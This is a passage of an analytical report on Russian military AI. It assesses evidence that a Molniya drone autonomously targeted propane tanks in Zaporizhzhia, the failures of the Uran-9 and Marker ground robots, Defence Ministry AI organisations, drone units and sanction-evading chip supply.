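The Molniya had no antenna, so a pilot could not have controlled it by radio. A fibre-optic drone also emits no radio signal and needs no antenna, but examiners are unlikely to have missed a spool of cable. The Molniya was therefore very likely flying without an operator when it reached the city.

The lack of an antenna does not show that the drone chose a target, because a drone flying to preset coordinates does not need one either. Such a drone might still carry a camera, terrain images and a computer, since Ukraine jams satellite navigation and a drone can navigate by matching camera images of the ground to stored ones. Apart from the recognition code, everything the investigators found is consistent with a drone flying to a fixed point.

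Bondar told Kramer that the Nvidia Jetson module "is the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. As with the Lancet, the module alone cannot show what the software does. But navigation by terrain images and target lock both run on cheaper, less powerful boards, so a Jetson suggests that the designers wanted more than these two functions. Ukrainian intelligence also reported finding a Jetson in Russia's new S-71M Monokhrom cruise missile on 12 August, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

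The code is better evidence, especially combined with the missing antenna. The Lancet's recognition software can mark a target for an operator to approve, but a drone that cannot contact anyone has no operator to see the mark. On such a drone, software that recognises propane tanks is useful mainly for attacking them without human help.

Kramer relies on what Ukrainian officials said they had read in the code. The reporters saw the debris of two drones that had not exploded and sent photographs of the computers to Nvidia. The company confirmed that they showed a Jetson Orin, which verifies the hardware but not the software. Nvidia said it does not sell the product in Russia, though resellers offer it widely.

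There is also some doubt about which drone the readable computer came from. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that investigators read modules "recovered from this attack" and from intact test drones, but the attack involved about six drones. The Insider places the computers in the wreckage of other Russian drones. Meduza notes that the Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed three people. If the code came from another Molniya in the same group, the fatal drone probably carried the same software, but this is an inference.

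The drone hit a wall before it reached any possible target, so its flight does not show whether it had chosen one. Investigators can say what its software was built to do, but not whether it had selected a propane tank by the time it crashed. Kramer's "most likely" about the propane tanks reflects this uncertainty.

Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the weapon to Kramer more modestly, as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". If he is right about the training, Russia has found a way round the shortage of pictures that Allen described in 2022, because a developer can generate as many images of simulated petrol stations as they want, from any height and angle.

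How autonomous the weapon was also depends on what counts as the target. If the target was the petrol station, a person selected it and the software only picked the point of impact, much as the Lancet reportedly aims for a battle tank's weak spot. If the target was a propane tank, the software selected it without a person's approval. The second reading is better if the software would have attacked any propane tank it recognised nearby, including one unknown to the people who programmed the flight. The code as officials describe it supports that reading, since it lists types of object rather than one particular tank. Still, a person made more of the decision here than in the reported V2U attack of May 2025, in which the drones are said to have abandoned their planned route.

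Bondar called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with such a system. Her April report had mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U, but without comparable documentation of a particular attack. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, was more cautious a month after the Times article. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), she described both countries as using semi-autonomous drones in combat and racing towards full autonomy.

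Two exiled Russian outlets, Meduza and The Insider, summarised the findings at length, but neither cites a response from Moscow. A denial without technical detail would do little to refute the findings, but Russia could dispute the account of the code more easily than the photographs.

Russia very probably built Molniyas to pick an object at a chosen site without an operator. One of them probably killed three people, though the evidence for this is weaker. An independent examination of the code and the fatal drone's computer would resolve much of the remaining uncertainty.

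### Ukraine's tests and Russia's long-range weapons

Ukraine has also tested drones that choose their own targets. Mykhailo Fedorov, its recently dismissed defence minister, described one in an interview published on 31 July (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). The drone works without a radio link. Ukraine had used it in test strikes in occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from these strikes.

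In June 2026 a report quoted Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, as saying that ten drones had cut their links near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them. If he is right, Ukraine used such a weapon two years before the Zaporizhzhia strike. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), and officially does not field weapons that select and attack targets without a person. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) limited the apparent first in Zaporizhzhia to "Russian-inflicted deaths", perhaps because of this claim.

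Small Wars Journal adds that weapons without a data link may leave no operator's log or video, which makes attacks hard to investigate and easy to deny. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia had an unencrypted computer to read, but Russia could encrypt later ones.

In a study published in November 2026, Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN extended the question to Russian drones and cruise missiles that fly hundreds of kilometres. The Geran-4 and Geran-5 jet drones and the Molniya already use a cheap navigation module that compares camera images with stored terrain. More powerful computers can detect and classify targets, and in theory an operator then approves them. According to the study, this arrangement is one step from full autonomy, and that step requires no new hardware or software.

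The study persuasively explains why Russia would take that step. Russia lacks the satellite or relay network needed to keep operators in contact with every weapon far behind the front, so at that distance it can attack only places whose coordinates it already knows. A weapon that finds its own targets could also attack moving vehicles and trains. The study adds that a 25% error rate would not deter a country that can launch cheap weapons in large numbers, though this military calculation leaves out the people hit by mistake.

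Russia's progress with these weapons is less clear. Frontliner reports that the Geran-4 can detect and strike targets on its own. But in September 2026 Beskrestnov still described AI target identification on Russia's Shahed-type drones as "a question of time".

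## Uran-9, Marker and the Defence Ministry's AI organisations

Volunteers first built the Molniya in their garages, and ZALA used software from its civilian drones in the Lancet. The Defence Ministry had its own plans for military robots long before either weapon reached Ukraine. In 2014 it launched a classified programme to develop them for land, sea and air by 2025, according to CNAS's *The Role of AI in Russia’s Confrontation with the West* (2024). Two armed ground robots, the Uran-9 and the Marker, received much of the publicity.

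### Uran-9

The Uran-9 looks like a small tank but has no crew on board. According to UNITED24 Media, it weighs 12 tonnes and carries a 30 mm cannon, a machine gun, anti-tank missiles and rockets. An operator controls it by radio from a command post. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank* gives its purpose as reconnaissance and fire support for army and counter-terrorism units in towns.

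Russia tested the Uran-9 in Syria. In April 2018 Andrei Anisimov, a senior researcher at a Defence Ministry institute, presented the results at a conference in St Petersburg. He concluded that the robot could not perform its assigned tasks. The American Foreign Policy Council calls his report a candid admission.

Control was the worst problem. According to the military news site SOFREP, operators could control the Uran-9 from an average of only 300–500 metres among low-rise buildings, although its advertised range was three kilometres. They lost control 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. The two long losses matter most because they could have left a vehicle with a cannon out of control for a total of three hours, compared with at most 17 minutes for all the short ones.

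A translation of the findings on the blog btvtinfo (2019) also lists six delays or failures of the cannon, eight faults in the missile-launching circuits and two failures of the thermal sight. Parts of the suspension were unreliable. These counts are hard to judge without knowing how much the robot drove and fired. Two other findings can be judged without that information: the Uran-9 could fire only when stationary, and it could not identify targets more than two kilometres away.

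UNITED24 Media credits the Uran-9 with a limited ability to keep operating after losing its signal, and even to find and engage enemy forces without manual direction. The Syrian trial gives little support for this. The robot was out of control for an hour and a half, which should not have happened if it could at least drive itself back into radio range. This suggests that the Uran-9 was remotely piloted and that the remote control worked poorly.

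Russia still accepted the Uran-9 into service in 2019. According to a February 2023 article by CNA analyst Samuel Bendett for West Point's Modern War Institute, the Defence Ministry indicated that it had made the necessary changes and bought a number of Uran-9s in 2021, but it gave no public sign of testing them apart from a brief appearance in that year's Zapad exercise. The ministry had also admitted after Syria that such robots were better suited to guard duty or a fixed position, under an operator's direct supervision.

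A year into the full-scale invasion, Bendett found no Uran-9s fighting in Ukraine, nor any of half a dozen other armed ground robots that Russia had developed. Two of those were conversions of a tank and an infantry fighting vehicle, with much better armour. The ground robots Russia did use were a very small number of remote-controlled mine-clearing vehicles. He thought the most likely reason was that the technology was not ready for a battlefield so full of drones and other countermeasures.

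### Marker

The Marker is smaller, at about three tonnes, and was the more ambitious project. The Advanced Research Foundation, a state body similar in role to the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, developed it with the robotics company Android Technologies and unveiled it around 2019. It was a test bed for computer vision, navigation and the control of groups of robots. In 2021 several Markers drove themselves through a forest to a preset destination, choosing their own route. The test showed autonomy in driving but did not involve selecting targets.

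Dmitry Rogozin, a former head of Russia's space agency who was promoting military technology in eastern Ukraine, made much larger claims. In January 2023, as Western countries were promising Ukraine tanks, he announced that the Marker would soon have its "baptism of fire". According to The Debrief, he told the state news agency RIA Novosti that the armed version would automatically detect and hit Abrams and Leopard tanks, a claim that, taken literally, describes a fully autonomous weapon. He said it would do this using an electronic catalogue of images in its control system.

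On 2 February he said that the first four Markers had arrived in the Donbas and that his team was "starting to download target images", working out how the robots would fight as a group and installing anti-tank weapons, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Former head of Russian Space Corporation sends Russian combat "robots" to Donbas* (2023). By his own account, the robots had arrived without the finished catalogue or the missiles on which his January claim depended.

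Bendett could not tell how much Rogozin meant to leave to the software. An operator might drive the Marker remotely, or the vehicle might drive itself and the operator would then pick the target. In the most autonomous version Bendett considered, the software would select targets and the operator would approve them. Even that version would be less autonomous than the one Rogozin had described to RIA Novosti.

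The reconnaissance version had better prospects. It can raise a drone on a cable to 150 metres, and Rogozin claimed the drone can see 15 to 20 km from there. The cable supplies power and replaces the radio link, so jamming has little effect. In Popular Science's *Russia’s robot tanklet is being pitched as an anti-armor tool*, Bendett said this role was more plausible than a contest with two of the world's most powerful tanks, and that there was a significant public-relations element.

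There is little public information about the episode. Rogozin's video showed two Markers coming off trucks, and Bendett expected any first test to take place well behind the front. The delivery is not evidence that the Marker could recognise a Leopard, let alone that it attacked one.

### Era, the AI department and the 2022 concept

The ministry also built up a research bureaucracy. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin founded Era by decree, a military technology park at Anapa on the Black Sea where army researchers and industry would work together on subjects that included AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*, a CNA study by Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues (2021), reported that the ministry and the Kurchatov Institute, a state research centre, were starting a peer-reviewed journal to publish Era's results. A journal is weak evidence about weapons development, and Era plays no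 part in any of the four case studies of Russian drone development in Bondar's 2026 report for CSIS, though secrecy may partly explain its absence.

In August 2022 the ministry announced a department for AI in weapons development. It wanted the department to bring together work scattered across its own directorates, research institutes and defence companies. CNA's analysts thought at the time that the department might become central to policy and direct the work itself. Bondar's account of how the drones were developed does not mention the department either.

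A few weeks earlier, on 26 July, the ministry had adopted a written concept for developing and using weapons with AI. Russia made it public at the United Nations in March 2023. Russia later cited the concept in a submission to the UN and said that Russian law fully provides for the guiding principles on such weapons that the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons approved in 2019. One of those principles is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons.

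That commitment does not require anyone to approve each target. An officer who launches a Molniya with no antenna can still be responsible for whatever it hits. Edmonds and colleagues found no clear official Russian distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and the military's encyclopedia defines a robotic system as one that acts both autonomously and with an operator. A draft civilian law published in March 2026 would regulate AI across the economy but, as Bondar points out, it exempts defence and security.

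### Rubikon and the Unmanned Systems Forces

The ministry has done better at organising drone units than at building robots. In August 2024 it set up Rubikon, officially a centre for advanced unmanned technologies, which is both a combat unit and a training school. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026) counts it among the Russian military's most important developments of 2024–2025.

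According to Bondar, Rubikon was partly modelled on volunteer projects such as Archangel, which the entrepreneur Mikhail Filippov founded in 2022. Archangel grew to have training centres in about 20 Russian cities and in occupied Ukraine. Its courses usually last two or three months, while some contract soldiers reach the front after three weeks of training in total. The ministry also absorbed existing volunteer drone units into Rubikon, along with their operators and tactics.

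Ukrainian units reported better Russian coordination and a new focus on targeting the equipment that Ukraine's drones rely on, such as antennas and satellite terminals. Rubikon's crews also travel along the front and set up local drone schools. None of this requires much autonomy. The improvement came mainly from experienced people choosing better targets and teaching others to do the same.

Defence Minister Andrei Belousov announced a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, in December 2024, and Russia formally established it in 2025 with Rubikon as its leading formation. The branch was still expanding in November 2026, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026). In *Rubicon Reveals Limits of Russia's Drone Centralization*, Dowling describes an attempt to scale up elite units through a central command, and doubts how far it can go. Scaling up is difficult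 because Rubikon gathered many of the best operators, and a whole branch of the armed forces cannot be staffed that way.

Belousov said on 29 June 2026 that the new troops were three times as effective as conventional units, according to Sputnik's *Russian Unmanned Systems Troops More Effective Than Conventional Units* (2026). This figure has the same difficulty. Even if it is right, it does not separate the effect of the new organisation from that of better crews and equipment, and AI may have contributed little to it.

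Vedomosti (2026), a newspaper, reported that Belousov also named two uses of AI in Russian drones, automatic target lock and navigation. Its headline changed the first to target recognition, a more advanced function. A week later the Molniya hit the apartment building in Zaporizhzhia. If Ukrainian officials have described the drone's code correctly, Russia was already testing software well beyond what its defence minister had described. He may have been talking only about drones in regular service, or preferred not to mention the tests.

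### What CNA and Bendett expected

In a 2021 study for the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, Edmonds and colleagues found that state companies and federal money dominated Russian AI, and warned that the neglect of private initiative could hurt it. They also doubted that Russia could yet build the fully autonomous vehicles that the Marker's developers had in mind. Both judgements have held up well, as has a more general one in CNA's summary of the study, that Russia might not drive AI innovation but would invest in using it. In 2026, Bondar describes Russian developers taking much the same approach, building applications on Western and Chinese models that anyone can download.

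The study's account of military opinion needs more qualification. Most Russian officers and experts wanted an operator to stay in the decision cycle, but some regarded total autonomy as inevitable. In a May 2024 report for CNAS, Bendett still found that Russian military thinking kept humans "firmly in the loop" for the near term. Within about 18 months, Ukraine was recovering V2Us that had no means of contacting an operator. Bendett may have been right about the doctrine, but it did not reliably predict what Russia would send into combat.

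CNA's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2022), a short reflection published by the same programme that September, found no sign in open sources that Russian forces were using AI in Ukraine, though it cautioned that AI has few visible indicators. That agrees with Allen's conclusion about the KUB, and Lancet footage first showed a target lock a year later. The analysts also noticed early that volunteers were changing the war by supplying commercial drones and training people to fly them.

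Their forecast has held up less well. They called the outlook for Russian AI and autonomy "bleak", mainly because of sanctions and the departure of technical specialists. By September 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian radio specialist, was saying that Russia had overtaken Ukraine in AI-controlled drones. The Russian state outlet RT readily repeated this, and Beskrestnov, as an adviser who wants Ukraine to catch up, has some reason to stress the gap. But even if the two countries were only level, Russia's position would be far from bleak.

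The forecast covered all of Russian AI, and the analysts were right about much of it. Russia does not compete with the United States or China in the most advanced models. It also had too few specialists, producing 3,048 AI graduates in 2022 against a government target of 15,500 a year by 2030. But the analysts overestimated how far a weapon depends on advanced models and large numbers of specialists. Keeping a drone pointed at a truck, or finding a fuel tank at a known petrol station, takes a small computer and a few competent engineers.

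Bendett's 2024 report is more cautious and has held up better. He warned of a large gap between what Russia said about its weapons and what they could do, and found it hard to establish whether the ministry had used AI in Ukraine at all. He also suggested that Russia might accept more risk in deploying AI the further it saw itself falling behind. The V2U and the autonomous Molniya are consistent with that, although jamming alone would be reason enough to build them.

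### Kronshtadt and the case for outsiders

Bondar attributes the progress that CNA had not expected to firms that sell to both civilian and military customers, and to volunteers like the Molniya's designers. In her view, Russia's most successful military AI came from these firms, which have more data and more chances to test their software. She contrasts them with Kronshtadt, a private company that depended on government contracts and had close ties to state research institutes.

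Kronshtadt makes the Orion, a large reconnaissance and strike drone. In 2021 the company presented a control station in which AI would take over part of the operator's work, and said the system was already in use. Ukrainian forces have since shot down Orions repeatedly. Specialists who examined the wreckage found many commercial American parts but none of the advanced computers that onboard AI usually needs. Bondar concludes that the Orion is a conventionally piloted aircraft with some automated assistance.

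The company's plans for swarms produced even less. It announced the Grom, an uncrewed combat aircraft that would direct up to ten small drones and reassign their tasks in flight. These drones, also called Molniya, were jet-powered and unrelated to the volunteers' cheap drone of the same name. In 2023 Kronshtadt brought in another manufacturer to develop swarm software, which Bondar takes as a sign that Kronshtadt's own efforts had failed. At a 2024 arms show it presented only a revised airframe. Ukrainian soldiers told CSIS they had seen no such swarm in combat, and by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

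The contrast is persuasive up to a point, but the two cases are not quite comparable. A large aircraft that has to survive and return is much harder to build than a small one that destroys itself, and sanctions and debt would have hurt Kronshtadt whatever its approach to AI. ZALA is also not much of an outsider, since it is part of the Kalashnikov group.

The V2U leaves a bigger gap in the argument. It is the most autonomous weapon in Bondar's report, but she does not name its maker in her case study. The maker could be a commercial firm or a volunteer workshop, but could equally be a state laboratory. Until the maker is known, her explanation is well supported for cheap drones with a target lock but much less so for weapons that choose their own targets.

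The ministry made some contribution to battlefield autonomy. Its money and orders put the Molniya into mass production, and Rubikon spread the skills needed to use such weapons. But neither of its publicised ground robots is known to have led to any of the drones that Ukraine has examined.

### Where the computing parts come from

CNA's other reason for pessimism was sanctions, which were supposed to cut Russia off from foreign electronics. Bondar used HUR's public database of parts from captured Russian weapons to test how well the sanctions had worked. In January 2026 the database contained more than 5,350 components. She found that 705 of them came from unmanned aircraft and could support AI: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors.

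US-based companies made more than half of them, including about 57% of the processors, 69% of the memory and 38% of the sensors. Chinese companies made less than 9% of the total. These figures are based on where a manufacturer is headquartered, so they do not show where a part was made or who sold it to Russia. China matters far more as a supply route, and since 2022 it has been the main channel through which restricted Western chips reach Russia.

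The count of 705 parts is also a poor measure of autonomy, because Bondar included every processor that could in theory run AI, as well as sensors such as gyroscopes and accelerometers, which an ordinary remotely piloted drone needs to fly level. A few finds are stronger evidence, such as the Nvidia Jetson computers in a Shahed and a ZALA reconnaissance drone, but Bondar says that such parts do not confirm autonomy.

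The count does show that sanctions have not kept suitable electronics out of Russian drones. In November 2025 Putin insisted that defence must rely exclusively on AI developed in Russia. Russia may achieve this for the software, but the drones that run it still depend on American chips.
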